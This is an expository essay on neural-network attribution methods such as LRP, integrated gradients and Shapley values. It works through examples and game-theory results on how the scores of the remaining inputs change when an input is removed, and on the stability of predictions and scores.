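# Do attribution scores stay consistent when inputs to a neural network are removed or added?

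## Attribution scores, removed inputs and counterfactual explanations

An attribution method explains a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input (a word in a sentence, a region of an image, a passage from a search engine) a number for how much it contributed to that output. This number is called an attribution score, or relevance in much of the literature. Developers use the scores to debug models, and a company can use them to give a customer some reason for an automated recommendation. The scores describe one particular input, so if we delete a word and compute them again, the remaining words will usually have different scores. Sometimes the scores change because the prediction now depends on those words differently, and sometimes because of the method or the odd sentence that the deletion left behind.

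Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, ran a sentiment classifier on the short film review "It's also, clearly, great fun." The classifier, a network that reads a text and returns the probability that it is positive, returned 0.979. Most readers would credit "great" and "fun", but the network may have reached that score some other way. An explanation is faithful only if it reflects what the output depends on, whether or not that seems natural to a reader.

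### Five ways to compute a score

The most direct method is to take a part out and see what happens. If f(x) is the output on the full input, the removal effect of part i is

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where the second term is the output without that part. Other names for it are the leave-one-out score and the occlusion score. When Kim and colleagues replaced the second comma of the review with padding, a filler that programs add to bring texts to equal length, the probability dropped to 0.890. The comma's removal effect is therefore 0.089, which is a lot for a comma. Kim and colleagues themselves measure the drop in the logarithm of the odds. The odds of a positive verdict fall from about 47 to 1 to about 8 to 1, or roughly 2.5 bits. Either way the method needs a separate run of the network for every part, and that gets expensive with long inputs.

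Gradient times input is much cheaper. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one nudges an input value, and the score is

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A network turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so a word's score is the sum of these products over its embedding. But the gradient only measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

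Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input. The baseline is an input that stands for absence, such as a black image or an embedding of zeros:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the line from 0 to 2 crosses the slope on its first half, and the score is 1. The scores for all parts add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness. The more general term is conservation, which covers scores that add up to either the output or its difference from a baseline. More than one set of scores can satisfy it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates that a curved line from baseline to input also conserves the total. Such a line can divide the total quite differently among the parts.

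Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took another route. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output, whose relevance is f(x), and works backward through the network. Each neuron k passes its relevance to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

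Here a is a neuron's activation and w is the weight of a connection. In practice, a small number in the denominator prevents division by zero. The total relevance is the same in every layer, down to the input. Bach and colleagues warned from the start that a decomposition can conserve relevance without being unique or meaningful. Their counterexample is a rule that gives every input's score the same sign as the prediction, so even evidence against the prediction is scored as evidence for it.

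Conservation is also harder to achieve in a transformer, the network design behind current language models, because transformers multiply input-dependent quantities together in attention, the step that determines how much each word draws on the others. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for transformers skipped whole blocks of the network. The AttnLRP variant sends relevance through both the attention weights and the values that they multiply, while the CP-LRP variant treats the weights as constants and sends everything through the values. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts the AttnLRP rules and presents conservation as a law. Yet in the image transformers of *HiLRP* (2026), AttnLRP kept only 0.29 of the total relevance and CP-LRP kept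 0.82, so it is safer to check the sum than to assume that it is conserved.

The last method comes from game theory. Imagine adding the parts of the input one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the output changes when part i arrives. The average of those changes is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

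F is the set of all parts, and f(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that these are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the output, absent parts get zero, and the scores satisfy a property they named "consistency". This property compares two models on the same input. If a part contributes at least as much in the second model as in the first, whichever other parts are present, its score in the second model must not be lower. The property doesn't cover how one model's scores compare across two inputs, though its name could suggest that it does.

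An example small enough for mental arithmetic shows most easily how far the five methods differ. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 to compare LRP with removal effects. The other rows below follow from the methods' formulas, with zero representing an absent input.

| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Sum |
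|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

When three factors have a product of 24, setting any one of them to zero lowers the output by 24, so each has a removal effect of 24. A conserving method instead divides a total of 24 among the three. LRP splits the relevance in half at each multiplication, so its scores depend on how the factors are bracketed, even though the bracketing doesn't change the function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for this product, but they can differ for other functions. For the minimum of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley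 value assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

### What it means to remove a word

Removing a word from a sentence is not as clearly defined as setting a factor to zero, because a network expects a complete input. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, point out that the output on an incomplete input has no exact definition. Whoever removes a word therefore has to choose what replaces it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 explanation methods that rely on a choice of this kind.

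For text, the simplest way to remove a word is to delete it and close the gap. This moves the later words up one position and puts words next to each other that were apart. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) gives an example in which deleting "is" raises the attention from "metric" to "amazing" from 0.07 to 0.12, while replacing "is" with the placeholder for unknown words raises it only to 0.08. Other placeholders are an embedding of zeros and the mask symbol, which stands in for the words that some language models are trained to predict. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) objects that using zeros assumes the zero vector carries no information, and uses a learned baseline vector instead. Another option is to leave the text unchanged and stop the network from attending to the word. Unlike deletion, this keeps the remaining words in their positions,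 according to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021).

A different approach is to put in another word that could plausibly stand there. A language model proposes candidates, and the researcher either samples one or averages the output over many, each weighted by its probability:

$$f(x_{\setminus i}) \approx \sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, \tilde{x}_i)$$

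Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over replacements for the removed inputs, conditional on all the inputs that remain, is the only form of removal consistent with the ordinary rules of probability. A cruder average, which draws the replacements independently of the remaining inputs, is easier to compute but can produce combinations that never occur. For images, the common replacements are grey pixels and blurring, though blurring removes only some of the information because something as large as a mountain remains visible.

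The way an input is removed changes the scores, often by a lot. Harbecke and Alt scored the words of the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which their classifier correctly called negative. The word "forced" got a high score when they replaced it with likely words, but not when they deleted it or used the unknown-word placeholder. The score was high because some likely words, such as "warm" and "beautiful", turned the prediction positive, though others, such as "cold" and "familiar", left it negative. Across a set of film reviews, scores from likely replacements correlated at 0.52 with scores from deletion and at 0.47 with scores from the placeholder, although all three are supposed to measure the same thing. On a task about grammatical correctness, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.21.

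Kim and colleagues found the same problem with words that carry no sentiment. These words scored 0.175 on average when they were replaced with zeros and 0.053 when the output was averaged over likely words. So much of the comma's score of 0.089 in "It's also, clearly, great fun" probably comes from the padding, since networks tend to be less confident about inputs unlike their training data.

*SyntaxShap* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It compared two kinds of removal, blocked attention and random replacement words, on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The difference was small, and the ranking of explanation methods stayed the same. This does not contradict Harbecke and Alt, who compared scores word by word, because the choice of removal can change the explanation a user sees for a given sentence without changing how the methods rank. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through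 Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over three kinds of removal, which is sensible for ranking methods but doesn't help anyone who has to interpret one score.

### Counterfactual explanations

Removing an input tests what the model would have done without it. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the model to decide otherwise. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions to people in this way. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the explanation says that it would have offered the loan had the income been £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model returned one result because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those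 values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible, which they describe as the "closest possible world". They add that several counterfactuals can be more useful than the closest one, because the smallest change may involve something the person cannot alter.

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that people could act on or contest without understanding how the model works internally. A counterfactual explanation therefore describes only how the decision depends on facts outside the model. Unlike an attribution method, which scores every part of the input but proposes no change, it gives no score to the inputs it leaves unchanged.

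The film review shows how much an attribution score and a counterfactual explanation can differ. When Kim and colleagues replaced the second comma with "not", the probability of a positive verdict fell from 0.979 to 0.457, just low enough to change the verdict. "It's also, clearly not great fun" is therefore a very short counterfactual explanation of the positive verdict. But the language model gave "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it lowers the weighted average by about 0.001 and the comma's score stays small. Harbecke and Alt separately measure how much the output varies with the word in a given position, using the standard deviation of the output over the likely replacements, which does not depend on the word that is actually there.

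### Two meanings of redistribution

Papers on attribution mostly use "redistribution" to describe a process within a single explanation. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) trained a network to sort newsgroup posts by topic and used LRP to pass a topic's score back through the layers to the words. Most layers split the relevance in proportion to each neuron's contribution. One layer keeps only the largest value it receives, so all the relevance there goes to the neuron that supplied that value. The input stays fixed throughout, and the total relevance should be the same at the top and bottom layers.

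The other meaning requires two explanations, one for the full review and one for the review without "clearly". The redistribution whose consistency is in question is the change in the scores of the words that occur in both versions. Conservation in the first sense does not settle whether this redistribution is consistent, because it fixes each version's total but not which of the remaining words gain or lose.

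### Four tests of consistency

What counts as a consistent change depends on what one expects of a score, and there are four expectations in use. They can conflict.

The strictest requirement is that a score should equal the removal effect. Harbecke and Alt list this requirement as Sensitivity-1, and You and colleagues use removal effects as the benchmark for LRP. In a purely linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, both quantities are the weight times the input, so the scores meet the requirement automatically. In the product of 2, 3 and 4, no conserving method can meet it, because its scores must add up to the output, 24, while the removal effects add up to 72. Real networks fall between these two cases. On BERT, a 2018 language model that You and colleagues trained further to classify film reviews, CP-LRP came closer to the removal effects than AttnLRP did.

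A less strict test is whether the remaining scores change in line with the output. Removing an input also removes its score. If that score equals the whole change in the output, as in a linear model, the other scores should stay the same. Otherwise, they should change by the difference. In the product 2 × 3 × 4, setting the 4 to zero lowers the output by 24, but the Shapley value of the 4 is only 8. The other 16 comes from the 2 and the 3, whose values both fall from 8 to zero.

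Attribution scores should also stay the same when an edit changes nothing important in the input. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, study when a small change to the input guarantees a small change in the scores. They assume a limit L on how fast the model's output can change as the input changes. The output on a partial input obeys the same limit if removed inputs are replaced with a fixed baseline, or if the output is averaged over replacements chosen without regard to the remaining inputs. The guarantee is weaker if the average is conditional on the remaining inputs, which is the most defensible method in theory. The limit then rises to L + 2BM, where B is the largest size the output can have and M measures how quickly the likely replacements shift when the remaining inputs change.

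The hard part of this test is deciding which inputs are unimportant, because an input can matter even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. Suppose a review contains both "great fun" and "hugely enjoyable", and either phrase is enough for a positive verdict. Deleting one of these redundant phrases may not change the probability, but the verdict then depends entirely on the remaining phrase, so a good attribution score for it should rise.

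Attribution scores can be checked directly on tasks where the correct scores are known in advance. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained small networks to read a sequence of numbers and add two of them, or subtract the second from the first. The correct scores are the two numbers, with a minus sign for the number subtracted, and zero for everything else. Removal effects correlated almost perfectly with the correct scores on addition, but on subtraction they assigned only about 25% of the total absolute score to the two positions that mattered, compared with 98% for gradient times input and 99% for the best version of LRP. Three other versions of LRP, which differ only in how they split relevance at a multiplication, failed even on addition. Arras and colleagues suspect that removal failed because the networks had always seen two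 relevant numbers in training and could not process inputs with only one. If so, removal effects, which the strictest test uses as its benchmark, were wrong even on a task as simple as subtraction.

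## What theory says about the scores that remain

Suppose a method gives the parts of an input the scores R₁, R₂ and so on, and these add up to the output f(x). Someone removes part i, and the method gives the remaining parts new scores R′, which add up to the new output. Before the removal, the remaining parts had f(x) − Rᵢ between them. Now they have the output on the shortened input. The difference is

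$$\sum_{j \neq i} \bigl(R'_j - R_j\bigr) = R_i - \bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\bigr]$$

The square brackets contain the removal effect of part i. The total of the remaining scores therefore rises if the removed part's score was larger than its removal effect, falls if it was smaller, and stays the same if they were equal. This holds for any method with conservation.

Scores that add up to the difference from a baseline obey the same identity, because the baseline's output cancels in the subtraction. In practice, two things can disturb it. If a mask symbol replaces the removed word, it may get its own score, which must be counted among the remaining scores. A method may also lose relevance between the output and the input, as AttnLRP did in the image transformers of *HiLRP*. If the amount lost differs before and after the removal, the sum of the remaining scores also shifts by that difference.

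### Three networks and one short review

Three imaginary networks each return 1 on the full review "great fun" and 0 on an empty one, but their outputs differ when the input is a single word. The attribution scores below are Shapley values.

| Network | Output on "great" alone | Output on "fun" alone | Scores of "great" and "fun" | Removal effect of "fun" | Score of "great" without "fun" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
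| Adds the words up | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Either word is enough | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs both words | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the additive network, deleting "fun" lowers the output by 0.4, which is exactly its score, so the score of "great" stays the same. In the network where either word is enough, deleting "fun" doesn't change the output, so the score of "great" rises by the 0.5 that "fun" had. This is reasonable, since the output now depends on "great" alone. In the network that needs both words, deleting "fun" lowers the output by 1 although its score was only 0.5, so the score of "great" falls by the other 0.5.

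A shift in the scores can therefore be correct. In two of the three networks, keeping "great" at 0.5 would be a mistake, because the score would no longer match the output. Heatmaps of real networks also shift after deletions, and that shift alone is not evidence that the method is faulty.

Whether two inputs are redundant can also depend on which output one explains. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and divides the difference among the neuron's inputs. In one example, a network adds two inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The reference value of both inputs is 0, where the sigmoid returns 0.5. With the inputs at 100 and 0, the output is practically 1, and the input at 100 gets the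 whole difference of 0.5. Setting the other input to 100 as well barely changes the output, but each input now gets 0.25, half the first input's earlier score.

The identity gives the same numbers in reverse. Removing one of the two inputs removes its score of 0.25 but does not noticeably change the output, so the other input's score rises by 0.25.

Shrikumar and colleagues treat the halving as a defect and recommend explaining the sum before the sigmoid, where each input has a score of 100 whether or not the other is present. But both sets of scores are correct for the output they explain, because the inputs add up before the sigmoid, while after it either one alone is enough to bring the output close to 1. Scores taken before the sigmoid are steadier, but they don't show that one input would have been enough. They also need a correction when there are several classes. An input that raises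 the score of every class equally doesn't change the final probabilities, yet it would get credit for each class, so Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the average over all classes from each weight. Gradient times input would hardly change in this example, but only because the sigmoid is flat at both 100 and 200, so the scores are close to zero throughout.

### How the change divides among the remaining parts

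After a deletion, the identity determines the total of the remaining scores. It determines an individual score only when that score is the only one left, as happens when the input had two words. For longer inputs, the most useful results on individual scores come from cooperative game theory. The players are the parts of the input, and the network's output on a subset of them is what those players can earn together.

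Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, restate a property that Roger Myerson found in 1980. Removing player j changes the Shapley value of player i by exactly as much as removing i changes the value of j:

$$\phi_i(v) - \phi_i(v_{-j}) = \phi_j(v) - \phi_j(v_{-i})$$

Here v is the game with everyone in it and v₋ⱼ is the game without j. The name for this property is balanced contributions.

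*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a game small enough to check by hand. Players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. The top row of the table shows the players' Shapley values, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

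| Players present | Total | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 25 | 5.33 | 8.33 | 11.33 |
| Without player 1 | 23 | | 10 | 13 |
| Without player 2 | 21 | 7 | | 14 |
| Without player 3 | 18 | 7 | 11 | |

Players 2 and 3 each gain 2.67 when the other leaves. The total also fits the identity. Player 3 had a value of 11.33, but the group earns only 7 less without it, so the other 4.33 goes to players 1 and 2.

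Myerson proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that has balanced contributions and always shares out the full total. Every other method that shares out the full total must therefore violate balanced contributions in some cases, as two examples from the previous section show. When a network computes 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, LRP gives the 2 a score of 6 and the 4 a score of 12. Setting the 2 to zero lowers the 4's score by 12, but setting the 4 to zero lowers the 2's score by only 6. For the minimum of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives the 1 the whole output and the 3 a score of 0. Setting the 3 to zero lowers the 1's score from 1 to 0, but setting the 1 to zero leaves the 3's score unchanged.

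Removal effects do have balanced contributions. The removal effect of j on the full input differs from its removal effect after i has gone by

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) - f(x_{\setminus j}) + f(x_{\setminus ij})$$

and swapping i and j leaves this unchanged. They escape Myerson's theorem because they don't add up to the output.

Casajus and colleagues describe balanced contributions as a fairness condition, but fairness matters more when dividing money among people than when scoring words in a sentence. A better reason to want the condition in attribution is that the joint effect of two inputs is symmetric. If removing one input strongly changes the other's score but the reverse is not true, the asymmetry comes from the method.

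The theorem assumes that both explanations use the same outputs for partial inputs. A program might replace words with a mask symbol when it computes Shapley values, while a user deletes a word, closes the gap and runs the program again. The two sets of Shapley values then belong to different games, and the symmetry can fail. The same problem arises in the games that Casajus and colleagues study, where a group's earnings depend on how the players outside it organize themselves, so there is no obvious way to define the game without a given player. They use a rule that averages over what the removed player might have done outside the group, and under that rule only one way of sharing again satisfies balanced contributions. The order in which players are removed also must not affect the resulting game. Deleting words from a sentence meets this condition, but replacing them one after another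 with a language model's suggestions may not, since each suggestion depends on the words already there.

### Interaction values

There is an exact formula for each individual change, too. It starts by splitting the output into what each group of inputs adds beyond the smaller groups inside it. For a pair, this interaction value is

$$m(\{i,j\}) = f(\{i,j\}) - f(\{i\}) - f(\{j\}) + f(\emptyset)$$

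For "great fun" it is 0 in the additive network, −1 if either word is enough, and +1 if the network needs both. For a larger group, it is likewise what remains after subtracting everything that the smaller groups within it account for. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this decomposition for a different purpose, under the name "monotone basis".

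The Shapley value divides each group's amount equally among its members. Deleting part i eliminates every group that contains i, so the score of j changes by

$$\phi_j(x_{\setminus i}) - \phi_j(x) = -\sum_{T \ni i,j} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

where the sum runs over all groups T that contain both parts. Half of −1 with the sign reversed is the gain of 0.5 in the network where either word is enough. In the three-player game, players 2 and 3 have an interaction value of −2 and the group of three has −5. When player 3 leaves, player 2 therefore gains 1 from the pair and 1.67 from the group of three, which makes 2.67. Swapping i and j leaves the formula unchanged, and this is why contributions balance.

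For Shapley values, deleting one word changes another word's score by an amount that directly measures how the two interact. If the score rises, the words were mostly redundant, and if it falls, they mostly depended on each other. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because a negative interaction between the pair can cancel a positive interaction in a larger group.

The full decomposition takes a lot of computation because a sentence of 20 words has over a million subsets. The four-term difference for removal effects above can be used instead, and takes only four runs of the network. In the network where either word is enough, it correctly shows that the removal effect of "great" rises from 0 to 1 when "fun" is removed. But it can miss redundancy among more than two words. If any one of three words is enough, deleting two of them leaves the output at 1 and the four terms cancel, even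 though removing one word raises the Shapley value of each remaining word from a third to a half.

### Other properties called consistency

Game theorists have a property called consistency that sounds like the opposite of all this, because the remaining scores do not change at all. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, proved that the Shapley value has it. The difference lies in how the player leaves. In their reduced game, the remaining players can still use the work of the departed player j, but they have to pay for it. A group S earns

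$$v'(S) = v(S \cup \{j\}) - \phi_j(S \cup \{j\})$$

where the last term is the value that j would have in a game with only itself and the members of S.

In the example, suppose player 3 leaves on these terms. Player 1 alone now earns 21 − 14 = 7, player 2 alone earns 23 − 13 = 10, and the two together earn 25 − 11.33 = 13.67. Together they earn 3.33 less than the sum of what each earns alone, so each gives up half of that difference. This leaves them with 5.33 and 8.33, the same as before player 3 left. They had 7 and 11 when player 3 simply disappeared.

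When a player leaves and takes its share, the total falls by exactly that player's score, so by the identity the others' total cannot change. Deleting a word lowers the output by the word's removal effect, which equals its score only in special cases. The reduced game has no practical counterpart for a network that reads text, because one would have to leave the word in the sentence and subtract its credit from every output. Hart and Mas-Colell consistency is therefore no reason to expect stable scores after a deletion. According to Casajus and colleagues, the same applies to players in Sobolev's earlier version from 1975, in which the departing player joins one of the others at random and again receives its payoff.

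Hart and Mas-Colell also relate Shapley values to removal effects. They proved that exactly one function, called the potential, has removal effects that add up to the total the group earns, and that a player's Shapley value is the effect of removing that player on the potential rather than on the output. In the example, the potential is 29.33 with all three players and 18 without player 3, and the difference is the 11.33 from the table.

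In machine learning, "consistency" usually means the property of that name from Lundberg and Lee, which compares two models on the same input. It is one of the axioms behind SHAP, the attribution method that they built on the Shapley value. For models f and f′ it reads

$$f'(S \cup \{i\}) - f'(S) \ge f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \ \text{ for all } S \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i(f') \ge \phi_i(f)$$

This rules out some earlier methods. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) points out that earlier scores for models made of many decision trees met the other SHAP axioms but not this one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the same condition as "strong monotonicity" and describes it as reasonable but not crucial.

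*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) includes an axiom that compares a model's attribution scores on two inputs. If the output never falls as a feature's value rises, raising that value must not lower the feature's score. The axiom does not restrict how the other features' scores change.

The SHAP axiom still applies to deletion if the second model is the original one with part i permanently blanked out, because that model's Shapley values are the scores after the deletion. Suppose i and j are redundant in every context, meaning that j contributes at least as much without i as with it, whichever other parts are present. Deleting i then cannot lower the score of j. If they instead support each other in every context, so that j never contributes more without i, the deletion cannot raise that score. Words in real sentences are often redundant in some contexts and supportive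 in others, and the axiom then doesn't determine the direction of the change.

### How far the scores can move

Lin and colleagues turned their limits on partial inputs, described in the previous section, into a bound on the scores. For removal effects and Shapley values it is

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\; g\, \|x - x'\|$$

where d is the number of parts, g is the limit L or L + 2BM depending on the form of removal, and the bars denote the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The bound is very loose. With 100 parts and g = 1, an edit of length 1 can move the output by at most 1, but the bound allows the scores to move by 20. Lin and colleagues concede that it is conservative. In their experiments, the scores did move less in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to make the output change more slowly.

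One step of their argument is more useful for deletions. Let δ be the largest change that deleting part i makes to the output on any subset of the input. Each contribution of another part j is the difference between two such outputs, so it can change by at most 2δ, and so can j's score, which is the average of these contributions. The bound therefore depends on i's effect on every subset, not only on the full input. In the network where either word is enough, "fun" adds nothing to "great", but it adds 1 to an empty review. Deleting "fun" can therefore leave the output unchanged and still double the score of "great".

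Lin and colleagues also compare how sensitive the scoring rules are to errors scattered over the outputs on partial inputs. Among the conserving rules that keep each score between the part's smallest and largest contribution, the Shapley value is the least sensitive, with a factor of √(2/d) for d parts. The Banzhaf value, which averages a part's contributions over all subsets with equal weight, is even less sensitive but doesn't conserve the total. Removal effects have a factor of √(d + 1), the worst among rules that treat equal contributors equally. For 100 parts, this is about 10, compared with 0.14 for the Shapley value. The main reason is that each removal effect is calculated by subtracting from the same f(x), so an error in f(x) affects every score.

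### Guarantees about the prediction

Other results give guarantees about the prediction rather than the scores. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, keep the highest-scoring parts of an input as the explanation and blank out the rest. In one of their examples, a Vision Transformer recognized a goldfish from the highest-scoring quarter of the image, but predicted an axolotl after they restored one more patch.

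They define two ways an explanation can resist such changes. It is incrementally stable with radius r if restoring any r or fewer of the blanked-out parts leaves the predicted class unchanged. It is decrementally stable with radius r if blanking out up to r of the low-scoring parts of the full input doesn't change the class.

Checking every combination is hopeless. If an image has 64 patches and the explanation contains 16 of them, the other 48 can be present or absent in about 281 trillion ways. Xue and colleagues instead replace the network with an average of its outputs on many masked copies of the input, each of which keeps any given part with probability λ. Since a part appears in only a fraction λ of the copies, blanking it out can change the averaged probability of a class by at most λ. The predicted class can change only if the leading class loses its whole lead over the runner-up,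 and r parts can close a gap of at most 2λr. The guaranteed radius is therefore

$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities, taken on the explanation alone for incremental stability and on the full input for decremental stability. With λ = 1/4 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, this gives 1.4, which guarantees one patch. Even complete certainty guarantees only two. A smaller λ extends the radius, but the network then has to classify images with most of their patches missing.

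Xue and colleagues tested this on photographs from ImageNet and short posts from Twitter. They needed only 64 masked copies per input, because they derived the masks for all parts from one shared random number. For SHAP explanations of the Vision Transformer, the decremental radii were larger than the incremental ones, as expected, since the network is more confident when it sees more of the picture. They also searched directly for patches that would change the prediction, and by that measure the explanations were often stable for up to half of the image, far more than the formula guarantees. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most of all for ResNet50, an older image network. SHAP tended to need the fewest parts to reach a radius of 1 in both directions, and plain gradients the most, but the differences were often small.

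These guarantees apply to the averaged model, not to the original network, and they quickly run out. Jin and colleagues therefore ask how often an addition changes the prediction, rather than whether any addition could. Their measure, soft stability, is the share of all additions of up to r parts that leave the predicted class unchanged. One can estimate it for any network by sampling additions at random. The number of samples needed to get within ε of the true share with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is now just the permitted chance of error, is

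$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, 150 samples are enough. Showing only that harmful additions are rare takes 22 samples, provided that none of them changes the prediction. One can then be 90% confident that at most a tenth of all possible additions would change it. This is much weaker than the guarantee of Xue and colleagues, because there could still be an untested patch that always changes the prediction. Large additions also count for more in the share than small ones, because there are more of them. With 147 hidden patches and a radius of 2, almost 99% of the possible additions contain exactly two patches.

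On 2,000 ImageNet pictures, explanations from SHAP and LIME were more stable than those from gradient-based methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on masked copies of the input. On Twitter posts with the language model RoBERTa, there was no clear difference in stability between the methods. Light averaging, with λ of at least 0.5, generally improved stability with little loss of accuracy.

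Jin and colleagues explain the improvement with interaction values. Averaging multiplies the interaction value of a group T by λ to the power of |T|, so it shrinks joint effects more than the effects of single parts. This should also make the scores steadier, although they then describe the averaged model instead of the original one. In the network where either word is enough, averaging with λ = 1/2 lowers the output on both words to 0.75 and the output on one word to 0.5. The Shapley value of "great" is then 0.375, and it rises by a third, to 0.5, when "fun" is removed. Without averaging, it doubles.

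None of the stability guarantees covers the scores. The explanation is computed from the original input and isn't recomputed after parts are removed or added. The guarantees also concern only the predicted class, so a probability could fall from 0.98 to 0.51 without violating them. Even a constant output doesn't guarantee stable scores, as "great fun" showed when either word was sufficient. Scores can also stay the same while the prediction changes. If the additive network classifies a review as positive when its output is above 0.5, deleting "great" lowers the output from 1 to 0.4 and changes the prediction to negative, while the score of "fun" stays at 0.4. Stability therefore has to be tested separately for predictions and scores.

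### Objections to Shapley scores

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the Shapley value is a poor general measure of importance. Several of their objections apply directly to redistribution, and so cast doubt on using the Shapley value as the standard for how scores should change.

The scores depend on what counts as a separate feature. Suppose a model uses features A and B, either of which is enough, and each has a score of 0.5. If a developer adds an exact copy of B as a third feature, the model's outputs on real data don't change, but the score of A falls to 0.33 if missing features are averaged out conditional on the known ones. If the model instead needs both A and B, the copy raises the score of A from 0.5 to 0.67. The same question comes up when a language model reads one fact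 in several passages. Kumar and colleagues worry that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different scores, since B might be a protected characteristic and its copy an innocent-looking substitute.

One reply is to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. A copy caused by B then gets zero, and the other scores don't change. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend on how much someone knows about the causes. That is a fair criticism, but I don't expect any conserving method to divide a total among an arbitrary list of features without depending on the list.

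*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes the choice of how to handle missing features as controversial. Averaging conditional on the known features can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, because that feature predicts one the model does use. Averaging without that condition avoids this problem but runs the model on combinations of features that never occur. Kumar and colleagues cite a demonstration that a model can exploit this by discriminating against real people but behaving well on the unrealistic combinations, which makes its SHAP scores look fair. The bounds of Lin and colleagues suggest that conditional averaging partly solves this, since it gives the same scores to two models that agree on all realistic inputs. A disguised model then looks no better than an openly discriminatory one. However, conditional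 averaging has a weaker guarantee when the input changes.

Kumar and colleagues also object that the standard derivation of the Shapley value assumes additivity, which requires the scores for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the scores for each game. They quote game theorists who call this axiom "mathematically convenient", and without it the Shapley value is no longer the only rule that meets the other standard axioms. Myerson's proof weakens this objection because it doesn't use additivity and shows that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies conservation and balanced contributions.

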